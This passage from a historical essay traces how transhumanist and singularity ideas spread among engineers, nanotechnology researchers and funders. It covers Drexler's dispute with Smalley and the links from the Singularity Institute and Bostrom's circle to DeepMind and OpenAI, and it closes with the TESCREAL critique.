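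The clearest examples of the ideas attracting money come from after 2000. Hughes reports that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched Singularity University in 2009, with backing from Google and other companies, on the campus of a NASA research centre. Entrepreneurs paid tens of thousands of dollars to attend and meet one another and venture capitalists. The billionaire Peter Thiel was the main backer of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. This later funding can't explain why engineers took up the ideas in the 1970s and 1980s, when there was much less money.

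Bold promises could also harm a researcher, so career ambition alone does not explain why anyone chose cryonics. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had not delivered what its promoters promised, and public funding for the field in Britain fell sharply. Drexler left life extension out of his lectures to space enthusiasts, which suggests he thought the boldest promise would put people off. Moravec was still a student in 1979 when he published an early version of his ideas in a science fiction magazine, which funding committees were unlikely to read.

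The professional explanation works best for people who had something to promote, such as a book, a course or a laboratory. It does little to explain why a programmer would spend evenings reading the Extropians' mailing list when conversation was the only reward.

### Who joined the World Transhumanist Association?

Much of the evidence about ordinary supporters comes from three surveys that the association carried out among its members. Campa gives the response rates and the answers on religion:

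| Year | Replies | Response rate | Secular | Religious or spiritual | Other or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 606 | 26% | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| 2005 | 586 | 36% | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 2007 | 760 | 20% | 64% | 31% | 5% |

In December 2007 the association sent its questionnaire to all 4,642 members. It reached 3,737 of them, who had ten days to reply. About 90 per cent of respondents were men, and 57 per cent lived outside the United States. The average age in the earlier surveys was in the early thirties.

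Four out of five members who received the 2007 questionnaire did not answer it, and they may have differed from those who did. The secular share hardly changed between surveys even though the response rate ranged from 20 to 36 per cent, which is somewhat reassuring. The rise in religious members between 2005 and 2007 may be partly due to changes in the answer choices. Campa notes that the later questionnaire added options, including "pantheist" and "Mormon", while the share who picked "none of the above" or "don't know" fell.

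Metanexus lists the ten statements with the most agreement in 2005. For example, 92 per cent thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent, and 80 per cent thought the same about living for hundreds of years. Hughes was looking for statements that would identify a transhumanist, so the list makes the members seem more united than they were.

Of those who answered, 78 per cent would consider having their minds uploaded "if it was the only way you could continue as a conscious person". The question assumes that the upload would be the same conscious person, which philosophers dispute. Campa recalls that many atheist members considered uploading highly speculative and often objected, "that wouldn't be you". A member who held that view could still answer yes, so the result does not show how many members believed they would survive uploading.

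Members were more divided about the singularity. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008), a critic's note on the third survey, reports that almost a third expected technology to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds was surprised that so many people would promote technologies they expected to end in disaster, though some may have read "cataclysmic" to mean only "very large". Most members wanted longer lives and better minds, but about two-thirds did not endorse the prediction, however they read it. This counts against the apocalyptic version of the religious explanation, at least for ordinary members.

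Hughes describes the movement's base as "affluent, educated, male, and American", although Americans were less than half of the membership in his own surveys. A later, less rigorous poll gives figures for occupations. Pellissier's *Transhumanists* (2012) covers 818 people who chose to answer an online questionnaire over nine days in July 2012. Of these, 27.8 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, and Pellissier puts the total at 37.9 per cent with the other sciences included. Only about 3 per cent of American workers had computing or mathematical jobs at the time, so technical people seem to have been heavily over-represented. Respondents gave curiosity as their main motivation, which fits the intellectual explanation, but people rarely admit religious or financial motives to a pollster.

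The poll does not show that the ideas were common among technical people. If 27.8 per cent of the association's 4,642 members in 2007 worked in computing or mathematics, that would be about 1,300 people worldwide. The United States alone had more than three million people in such jobs, so even if all 1,300 had been American, fewer than one in 2,000 people in those jobs there would have belonged. Many more may have agreed with the ideas without joining, but a survey of members would not include them.

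It also cannot show why people joined, because everyone in the sample was already a member and the association may have changed their beliefs. For example, someone who joined out of interest in life extension might have picked up the computational view of mind from other members.

Evans's bioengineering professors, few of whom are likely to have belonged to a transhumanist group, make a useful contrast:

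| | Association members, 2005 | US bioengineering professors, 2024 results |
|---|---|---|
| Favour much greater intelligence | 92% | 49% |
| Favour much longer lives | 80% (hundreds of years) | 50% (140 healthy years) |
| Atheist or agnostic | 46% | 28% |

The surveys used different wording and were nearly 20 years apart, so the exact gaps between their results mean little. About half of the professors favoured a healthy life of 140 years, and 83 per cent favoured making people immune to infectious disease. They were much less keen on the larger transhumanist programme. Only 21 per cent agreed that humanity should design what future humans are like, and 87 per cent agreed that part of being human is to die eventually. An engineer can apparently support many of the improvements that transhumanists want without accepting transhumanism.

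### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Most engineers knew that computers were getting faster, and a great many read science fiction, so neither fact can explain why only a few took up the ideas. To find out what does, a researcher would have to compare engineers who had encountered the ideas equally often but reacted differently. Otherwise, science fiction readers might seem more receptive simply because they came across the ideas more often.

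Suppose, for example, that a researcher found several hundred engineers who had all read *Engines of Creation* when it came out, and could establish what each had believed beforehand. The explanations would predict different converts:

| Explanation | Who should be most likely to take up the ideas |
|---|---|
| Intellectual | Those who already thought of minds as computation and trusted long-term trends |
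| Cultural | Those who read science fiction or distrusted government, even if they had the same technical views as the others |
| Religious | Those who had lost a faith or kept religious habits of thought, again with technical views held equal |
| Professional | Those whose funding depended on public attention, who might also sound more confident in public than in private |

Drexler's study group at MIT could have been a small version of this test, but a researcher would also need records of the members' earlier views and of anyone who remained unconvinced.

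No published study appears to have made this comparison. *The Techno-centred Imagination* (MacFarlane 2018) comes closer than the membership surveys to showing how supporters think. MacFarlane spent 24 months observing, interviewing and surveying advocates of human enhancement. He concluded that their focus on technology lets them keep a scientific, materialist view of the world while enjoying much more extravagant visions of the future. If so, the intellectual and religious explanations would complement each other. But MacFarlane studied advocates, long after 2000.

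Evans, by contrast, set out to study engineers whether or not they were interested in transhumanism. *Religious Values and Human Enhancement* describes his plan to interview and survey both biomedical engineers and the public, and to find out which values divide them. His questionnaire for the professors covers religion, politics, attitudes to nature and whether humans resemble machines, so it touches on three of the four explanations. It has no question about whether they had read any transhumanist writing. The individual answers could show whether the professors who think of humans as machines are the ones who want to improve them, but the published results give only the totals for each question.

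The questionnaire also contains an experiment in which Evans told the professors about a safe way to improve a healthy person's memory, but varied the method at random: meditation and hypnosis, a drug, modified cells or a small device in the brain. A researcher could adapt this by describing the same proposal to some engineers as a technical project and to others as a way to defeat death, and comparing their support. The results would apply to engineers today, but not necessarily to those who first read Moravec and Drexler in the 1980s.

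## How far had established science accepted the ideas by 2002?

By 1993 the ideas had plainly reached the lowest of the three levels of acceptance, appearance in technical venues, where Good, Drexler and Vinge had all published. It is harder to find out whether other researchers used the ideas and whether institutions supported them. The evidence is best for nanotechnology, because a researcher counted citations and questioned leading scientists, and governments recorded their spending.

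### Who read Feynman's talk?

On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which he suggested that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. Many histories treat it as the beginning of nanotechnology. The anthropologist Toumey (2005), in *Apostolic Succession*, asked whether the talk had influenced the people who first learned to see and move single atoms. He chose three breakthroughs:

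- the scanning tunnelling microscope, for which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM filed a patent in 1980;
- the atomic force microscope, which Binnig invented in 1986 with help from Calvin Quate and Christoph Gerber;
- the first controlled movement of individual atoms, published in 1990, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms.

Toumey searched the *Science Citation Index*, which records the references in scientific journals, for papers that cited the talk. He did the same for Drexler's 1981 paper. The longer version of his study, Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, gives enough totals to compare the two:

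| Period | Citations of Feynman's talk | Citations of Drexler's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3 | – |
| 1970s | 4 | – |
| 1982–94 | 63 | 56 |
| 1995–2004 | about 265 | 73 |
| Total | 336 | 129 |

The figures for 1995–2004 are the totals minus the earlier citations, so Feynman's may include one or two from 1980 and 1981. Nearly four-fifths of the citations of his talk came at least 35 years after he gave it. Some of the earliest were critical. In 1969 two computer memory researchers called his idea of storing data in single atoms "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned".

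Toumey also wrote to the scientists. Binnig, Rohrer, Quate and Eigler all replied that the talk had not influenced their technical work, and Binnig had still not read it. Four other leading figures in the field also said that the talk had not influenced their technical work. One of them, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, thought most people had become excited about nanotechnology for their own reasons and had then "leaned on Feynman as part of their justification".

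Scientists have an interest in appearing original, so these denials need support. The patents for the two microscopes provide some, since neither cites Feynman. Eigler's case is less clear. He had read the talk as a graduate student, forgotten doing so, and looked it up again within weeks of moving his first atoms. The talk could have shaped what he thought worth trying without affecting how he did it.

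At least one experiment did come directly from the talk. Feynman had offered $1,000 to anyone who could shrink a page of text to 1/25,000 scale. In 1985 Thomas Newman and Fabian Pease at Stanford used an electron beam to write the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* at that scale, and claimed the prize from Feynman.

Toumey compares Feynman with Gregor Mendel, who discovered the laws of heredity decades before other biologists independently rediscovered them. Mendel deserves credit for being first, but he did not cause the later discoveries.

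### Did Drexler make the talk famous?

Drexler told Toumey that he came across Feynman's talk in a 1979 article in *Physics Today* while looking for references for his 1981 paper. He had already begun to work out his own ideas, so the talk was not their source.

Drexler then promoted Feynman's talk for decades and presented his own work as its true continuation. Toumey gives him much of the credit for the talk's rediscovery. When Feynman's son Carl was asked whether any scientist had gone into nanotechnology because of the talk, he answered, "I don't think so, except for Drexler."

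The citations support this less well than the rest of Toumey's argument. Only 31 of the 336 papers that cite the talk also cite Drexler's paper. A 1992 reprint in a conference volume from Drexler's Foresight Institute accounts for 2.1 per cent of citations from 1993 to 2004, while a reprint in an engineering journal the same year accounts for 14 per cent. Citations also began to climb soon after Eigler moved his atoms and *Science* printed an excerpt from the talk in a special issue on nanotechnology. Many scientists could therefore have found the talk without Drexler's help.

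Feynman may have mattered more to politicians than to scientists. When Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee in June 1992, Al Gore remarked that researchers at the cutting edge had been surprised to find that Feynman had outlined their whole field.

Drexler's claim to be Feynman's heir also depends on which parts of the talk one reads. Feynman discussed tiny factories, but also better electron microscopes, smaller computers and a surgeon that a patient could swallow. The Soft Machines blog post *Was Feynman the founder of nanotechnology?* says that only a very selective reading could make the talk support any single version of nanotechnology.

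### What citation counts miss

Citation counts don't show how much scientists used a paper. The biochemist Christof Niemeyer cited Drexler's 1981 paper nine times in seven years, more than anyone else Toumey found. He mentioned it near the start of his articles, as an early suggestion that biological molecules could serve as parts, but took no data or methods from it. A 1983 article in *Nature* by the protein scientist Carl Pabo is better evidence of use than those nine citations, because it followed Drexler's suggestions for designing proteins in some detail. Pabo told Toumey that Drexler's paper was a key source of his motivation.

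The index misses some references. It lists Feynman's name under several misspellings, and it omits the *Physics Today* article that led Drexler to the talk. It also cannot record conversations. After Toumey's first article appeared, a reader from Caltech objected that people there had discussed the talk far more than they had cited it. The Caltech physicist Michael Roukes had already written that the talk had inspired two decades of his research. Toumey found the objection credible but "practically impossible to verify".

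His archival research also showed that Conrad Schneiker helped spread the ideas, which a citation count would have missed. Schneiker was a graduate student in Tucson and a member of the L5 Society, the space-colony group. He learned the word "nanotechnology" from Keith Henson, the society's co-founder, and read early drafts of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. In 1985 he began writing short papers, mostly unpublished, which argued that a scanning tunnelling microscope could pick up and place single atoms. He called such a microscope a "Feynman Machine".

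That October Paul Hansma, a physicist who was building such microscopes in Santa Barbara, wrote to Feynman about the possibility and credited Schneiker with the suggestion. Schneiker spent the summer of 1987 at IBM's laboratory in Zurich and later shared a patent with Dieter Pohl, a manager there. Binnig and Rohrer used the phrase "Feynman Machine" in print in 1987. Enthusiasts had evidently reached one of the field's most important laboratories, though only after the microscope had been invented there. Pohl enjoyed talking to Schneiker but remembered most of his ideas as "too futuristic for real research".

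No study like Toumey's appears to exist for Good's chapter or Vinge's paper. A citation total from a modern database would not be a substitute, because it would mix citations from before 2002 with the much larger number since, and citations by working AI researchers with those by philosophers, journalists and critics. Someone would have to sort the citations by year, read each one in context, and ask the leading AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s whether either work had affected their research.

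### A programme that left Drexler out

At Caltech on 21 January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across US government agencies. He quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to roughly $460 million in 2001 and nearly $700 million in 2002. Most of this money paid for materials, electronics, instruments and chemistry, and the initiative had no programme to build Drexler's assemblers.

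Drexler blames his exclusion on Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which the magazine *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. He named his sources in the essay. He had spoken at the Foresight Institute's first conference in 1989, and in 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it came out.

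Joy had thought that intelligent robots were a long way off, but recent progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, the result of 30 years of doubling every 18 months. He feared that anyone with enough knowledge might then be able to make something that copied itself out of control. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an engineered germ or a replicating machine might not need rare materials and large installations. Coenen (2014) writes in *Transhumanism and its Genesis* that Joy's essay and the efforts of American and German opinion leaders set off an international debate in the press and the universities.

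In Drexler's account, which Toumey summarises, the initiative's leaders worried that Joy would turn the public against nanotechnology, so they declared that molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his proposal, was not feasible and removed it from their definition of the field. The fear of losing public support was real. Drexler quotes the chemist Richard Smalley, a leading campaigner for a national programme, who dismissed the dangers as a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from nanotechnology.

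But many scientists had rejected Drexler long before Joy wrote. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard, who helped edit the initiative's planning report in 1999, told Toumey in late 2004 that he had spent about 15 years distancing himself from Drexler. He had named his laboratory group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word "nanotechnology". Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Joy's essay probably made the initiative's leaders more anxious to exclude Drexler in public, but even without it they would have had little reason to put him in charge of anything.

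Drexler's allies saw this as a bait and switch. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians in Washington who discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology had Drexler's version in mind, not stain-resistant trousers. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described national policy as rejecting the field's original goals. If the politicians did misunderstand what they were funding, Drexler's ideas helped win money for research that did not use them.

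The exclusion was not complete. In the late 1990s a group at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated gears made from carbon nanotubes and published the results in the journal *Nanotechnology*. The work both used and supported the ideas on a small scale, though the gears existed only as computer models.

### Could an assembler do chemistry?

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and called it the "trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology. He and his colleagues found fullerenes in 1985, a year before the book came out, so Toumey's 2005 article goes too far in suggesting that the book led to the prize. By 2001 Smalley had become the book's best-known critic.

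He set out two objections that year in *Scientific American*. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and the many manipulators needed to control them would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the manipulator and could not be released. Putting every atom in its place would therefore take "magic fingers", a phrase the Foresight Institute quotes.

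Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed it with three further letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. Drexler called the fingers objection a straw man, because he had never proposed to hold each atom separately. He said his assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms inside them would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers.

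Drexler was right about his own work on this point, since his 1981 paper already describes positioning reactive groups. Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said it would have to work in water. Living things make a vast range of substances, he argued, but not steel, copper or silicon crystals, so a machine limited to their chemistry could not build a radio or a laser. If Drexler meant some other chemistry that did not need water, Smalley wrote that it had "eluded us for centuries" and asked to hear about it.

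Smalley's statement that enzymes work only in water was too strong. In 1984 chemists at MIT had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with only a trace of water. But this did little to show that enzymes could make steel or silicon, and it was fair to ask what tools an assembler would use instead.

Drexler replied that his machines would contain no enzymes. He asked readers to think of a factory, with computers for control, conveyors for moving parts, and positioning devices of different sizes. In a liquid, chemists must rely on differences in how readily each part of a molecule reacts. A machine that held the reactants could keep everything else away from them and press them together repeatedly at the best angle, which would speed up the reaction much as a catalyst does.

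He expected such machines to be extremely productive. An arm a millionth of the normal length travels only a millionth as far per stroke, so at the same speed it can make a million times as many strokes a second. He warned that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect disarm itself.

Smalley was still not satisfied, and by now he was angry. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but rarely the one the designer wanted, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. The atoms have to follow a particular path as old bonds break and new ones form, and steering them along it takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, which he said is an enzyme. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably without one.

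This argument was stronger than the one about fingers, but it claimed less, because it still left a short list of possibilities. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho at Cornell had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule in a vacuum and bond it to a chosen iron atom. A machine could evidently put one molecule where an experimenter wanted it, but Drexler needed this to happen millions of times with hardly any mistakes.

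Even rare mistakes could spoil one of Drexler's million-atom assemblers. If a machine built it one atom at a time and one step in a million went wrong, the chance of a perfect copy would be about 37 per cent. If one step in 10,000 went wrong, the chance would be practically zero. Drexler thought the right reactions would be as reliable as switching in a computer, and he planned to include spare parts to allow for failures. He published his supporting calculations in *Nanosystems*, which he said had survived a decade of scrutiny. But checking the calculations doesn't establish whether the reactions work in practice, and by 2003 experimenters had tried very few of them.

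At the end of the last letter, Smalley wrote that he had spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the pupils were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. His concern may well have been sincere, but it has no bearing on the chemistry.

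Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. In 2003 an early version of a nanotechnology bill in Congress called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law ordered one on "molecular self-assembly", a different process in which molecules arrange themselves. The National Research Council committee that did the study examined Drexler's proposal anyway. It reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast, or with how many errors, and it recommended funding experiments to find out. These findings did not support Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible, though they also gave little support to Drexler's confidence in it.

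Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to overcome poverty and disease. Nobody has built a molecular assembler yet, and three years of the decade are left.

### The converging technologies report

While Smalley and Drexler were arguing, two US government bodies published a report that read more like *Extropy* than like a research plan. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Roco and Bainbridge, 2002) collected the contributions to a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held the workshop near Washington in December 2001.

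The workshop brought in people from government, universities and industry. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, wrote a chapter. So did the sociologist Sherry Turkle and the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who connected monkeys' brains to robot arms. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard had tried for years to avoid being associated with Drexler, but he is named in the opening credits of this volume, which made bolder promises than many of Drexler's.

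The report recommended that the United States make technologies for enhancing human abilities a national research priority. It also wanted to reorganise education, starting in the lowest grades, so that pupils would learn the sciences as a connected whole. Many of its examples were modest, such as better aids for disabled people, but others had close parallels in transhumanist writing:

| Passage in the report | Earlier parallel |
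|---|---|
| Minds could run on new hardware "just as old video games are today" | Moravec's transfer of a mind to a computer |
| Humanity becomes an interconnected "brain", which some contributors call a "hive mind" | Bernal's compound mind; Moravec's community mind |
| People live indefinitely, travel at the speed of light and direct their own evolution | Moravec's uploaded travellers; More's definition of transhumanism |

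The passage about video games came from Warren Robinett, who had designed the Atari game *Adventure*. By 2002 people could play that game on ordinary computers through software that imitated the original console, so he may have thought of the comparison without reading Moravec. The link to transhumanism is clearer for William Sims Bainbridge, one of the two editors, who worked at the National Science Foundation. He was a sociologist of religion with a sympathetic interest in transhumanism, and he later published the pilot survey of attitudes to transcending human limits. Coenen singles out the two editors for their bold claims.

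The report had official sponsorship, but a disclaimer in its front matter attributes its opinions, conclusions and recommendations to the authors, not the government. *Carried Away with Convergence*, in The New Atlantis, calls the report a collection of "various and unrelated statements". One contributor, Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist who studies disability, departed from the general mood by objecting to the treatment of disabled people as defects for technology to repair.

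Extropians noticed the report at once. On 11 July 2002 Smigrodzki (2002) posted a press release about it to their mailing list under the title *NSF champions transhumanism*, adding that it was nice to see major scientific organisations "catching up to transhumanism" and hoping the newcomers would not "spoil the fun". Two hours later Davis (2002), in *ConvergingTechnologies*, posted a link and admitted having read only the titles. Neither had read the report before posting, and two messages cannot represent the whole list, but they show that some transhumanists saw the report as a sign that scientific institutions were coming round to their view.

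### Critics, Europe and the money

In 2002 CNET reported that some critics doubted the report's promises, while others feared that the technologies would do more harm than good. It thought it unclear whether anyone would, or should, follow the recommendations. The New Atlantis, a conservative-leaning journal of technology and society, was much harsher. Its editors compared the report to 1950s magazine articles about the wonders of the year 2000. They complained that it gave ethics only lip service, and quoted a warning from early versions that without bold action "we may become the victims of unpredictable catastrophe". The report's editors had cut this line from later versions, which suggests that they too thought some of the report had gone too far. The New Atlantis published the defence of Drexler a year later, so it was not hostile to ambitious technology in general.

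The European Commission asked its own group of experts for a report, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004) accepted that the fields were coming together but rejected enhancement as the goal. It recommended engineering *for* the mind and body rather than engineering *of* them. A better hearing aid or a classroom designed around how children learn would count, but rebuilding the brain would not. The group wanted Europeans to choose a social problem first and then bring together whatever disciplines could help, including the social sciences and humanities.

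The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, was also doubtful. In October 2003 it published *Beyond Therapy*, a long and mostly critical study of using medicine to make healthy people stronger, happier or longer-lived. Another part of the US government had sponsored a case for enhancement no more than 16 months earlier.

Congress did not create the national programme of human enhancement that the report had proposed. Roco and Bainbridge organised further conferences and edited more volumes. Spohrer and Engelbart (2003) drew on the report in a paper about the promise and peril of accelerating progress, but Jim Spohrer of IBM had contributed to the report, so the paper is little evidence of the report's influence on anyone else. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was already funding work on connecting brains to machines, but through its own programmes and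 for purposes such as controlling artificial limbs.

The nanotechnology initiative kept growing. In December 2003, two days after the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared, Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. It required the programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Federal law now included a central idea of the singularity, but as a concern for officials to consider, and the law did not set aside money for building such a machine.

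### Chalmers on academic neglect

The singularity had received much less official attention than nanotechnology. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended a version of Good's argument, wrote that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not shown the great interest in the subject that one might expect. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his article at the time. Most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspected that academics stayed away because the idea seemed speculative, and he thought this was a pity.

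He was advocating more research, which gave him a reason to stress the neglect, but he also listed exceptions, including work by Moravec, Bostrom and Hanson, who had all taken part in transhumanist circles. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist outside those circles, organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in April 2000, the month Joy's essay came out. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy all spoke at Stanford. The Stanford symposium gave the idea a public hearing at a university, but Hofstadter had arranged it partly because he was troubled that so few of his colleagues were discussing such forecasts.

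Chalmers's assessment is an informed impression, not a survey. It also covers the eight years after 2002, which makes it stronger evidence of how little had happened by 2002, unless academics lost interest after that. His article did more to change the situation than most of the work he listed. In 2012, 47 years after Good's chapter, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published more than 20 replies to his article.

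## How much do today's AI laboratories owe to these writers?

Most academics ignored Good's argument, but Yudkowsky, a 17-year-old on the Extropians' mailing list, had decided to devote his life to the singularity. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" and offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Four years later he founded an institute whose conferences helped connect the start-up DeepMind with its first major investor.

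The philosopher Émile Torres makes the much larger claim in *TESCREAL* that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, emerged from a movement that dates back to the early 1990s. A laboratory could owe such a movement its aims, its money or its methods, and the evidence for each is very different.

### The Singularity Institute

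Two years after his announcement, Yudkowsky (1998) described how he came to the subject in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a journalist's book about cryonicists, space colonists and other enthusiasts. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. On page 47 he read a sentence about human history reaching a singularity and thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

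He posted this the day after Hanson opened the online discussion of Vinge's idea, so he had some reason to overstate Vinge's importance. But his account of Vinge's influence is unusually well supported, because he named the page and had published his own essay within a few months of reading it. The message also shows how little he worried about safety in 1998. He accepted that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms, and still called the singularity "the only sane way to go".

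In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the singularity. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and his wife, Sabine. The institute at first planned to build the AI itself. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) quotes a 2002 appeal that raised the question of whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else.

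By then Yudkowsky had begun to worry about the goals such a machine would have, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, finds that the discussion still followed Yudkowsky in expecting the first superintelligent machines to be either friendly or hostile. The institute eventually stopped trying to hasten the arrival of such machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, an idea it credits to Good.

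From 2006 the institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe* puts attendance in 2009 at more than 900, with Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Wolfram among the speakers. Kurzweil had joined the institute as an adviser and later sat on its board, and his friend Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it money. Yudkowsky had earlier complained that Kurzweil was selling ordinary technical progress under the singularity brand, but the alliance gave the institute a famous name.

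### DeepMind and its first investor

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, is the best evidence that ideas passed to the company as well as money. In the early 2000s he suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference on nanotechnology, but Legg apparently thought of it independently. His 2008 doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*. According to *Shane Legg*, an old encyclopedia entry, he also won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

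LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. According to Business Insider, he knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel made DeepMind's first significant investment, about $2.25 million.

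Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also supported the Singularity Institute, later invested in DeepMind. Some accounts exaggerate his part. A commenter, apparently Tallinn, replied to a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

Hassabis's long preparation suggests that he went to the summit to find an investor, so the meeting is weak evidence that he got his aims from the people there. DeepMind's methods came from elsewhere. Its first famous program, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the foundations of both techniques to academic research.

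### Bostrom's institute and OpenAI

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Anders Sandberg, another regular on the Extropians' list, worked there, and Robin Hanson was an associate. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* also links the institute to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

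Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about dangerous machines to the people who would start OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI that December, wrote on his blog that the book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

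Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He was partly teasing, since he added that Yudkowsky, who by then wanted to stop AGI, had done more than anyone to speed it up. Altman's posts from 2015 are better evidence, because he wrote them before he was explaining the origins of a famous company. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also attributes the founding of OpenAI to the writings of AI "doomers".

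Some of OpenAI's early money came from the same circles. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, granted it $30 million, nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million OpenAI raised in donations. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. These sums mattered when the laboratories were young, but Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Amazon and Google later invested billions in Anthropic.

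### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for the ideologies that they believe drive the race to AGI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalism here refers to a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

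Gebru and Torres published their main paper in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, gives the central argument that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes therefore survive among people building AGI, while companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on this argument to object that the promised future for all humanity leaves out Black and marginalised people.

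The history supports parts of the claim that the aims of AI laboratories can be traced to eugenics. Haldane wanted to breed better people, and Huxley led the Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which he had called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. But Huxley was probably not the source of the Extropians' transhumanism, and Yudkowsky named Vinge as the writer who changed his life. The claim needs better evidence of a link between the early eugenicists and these later writers.

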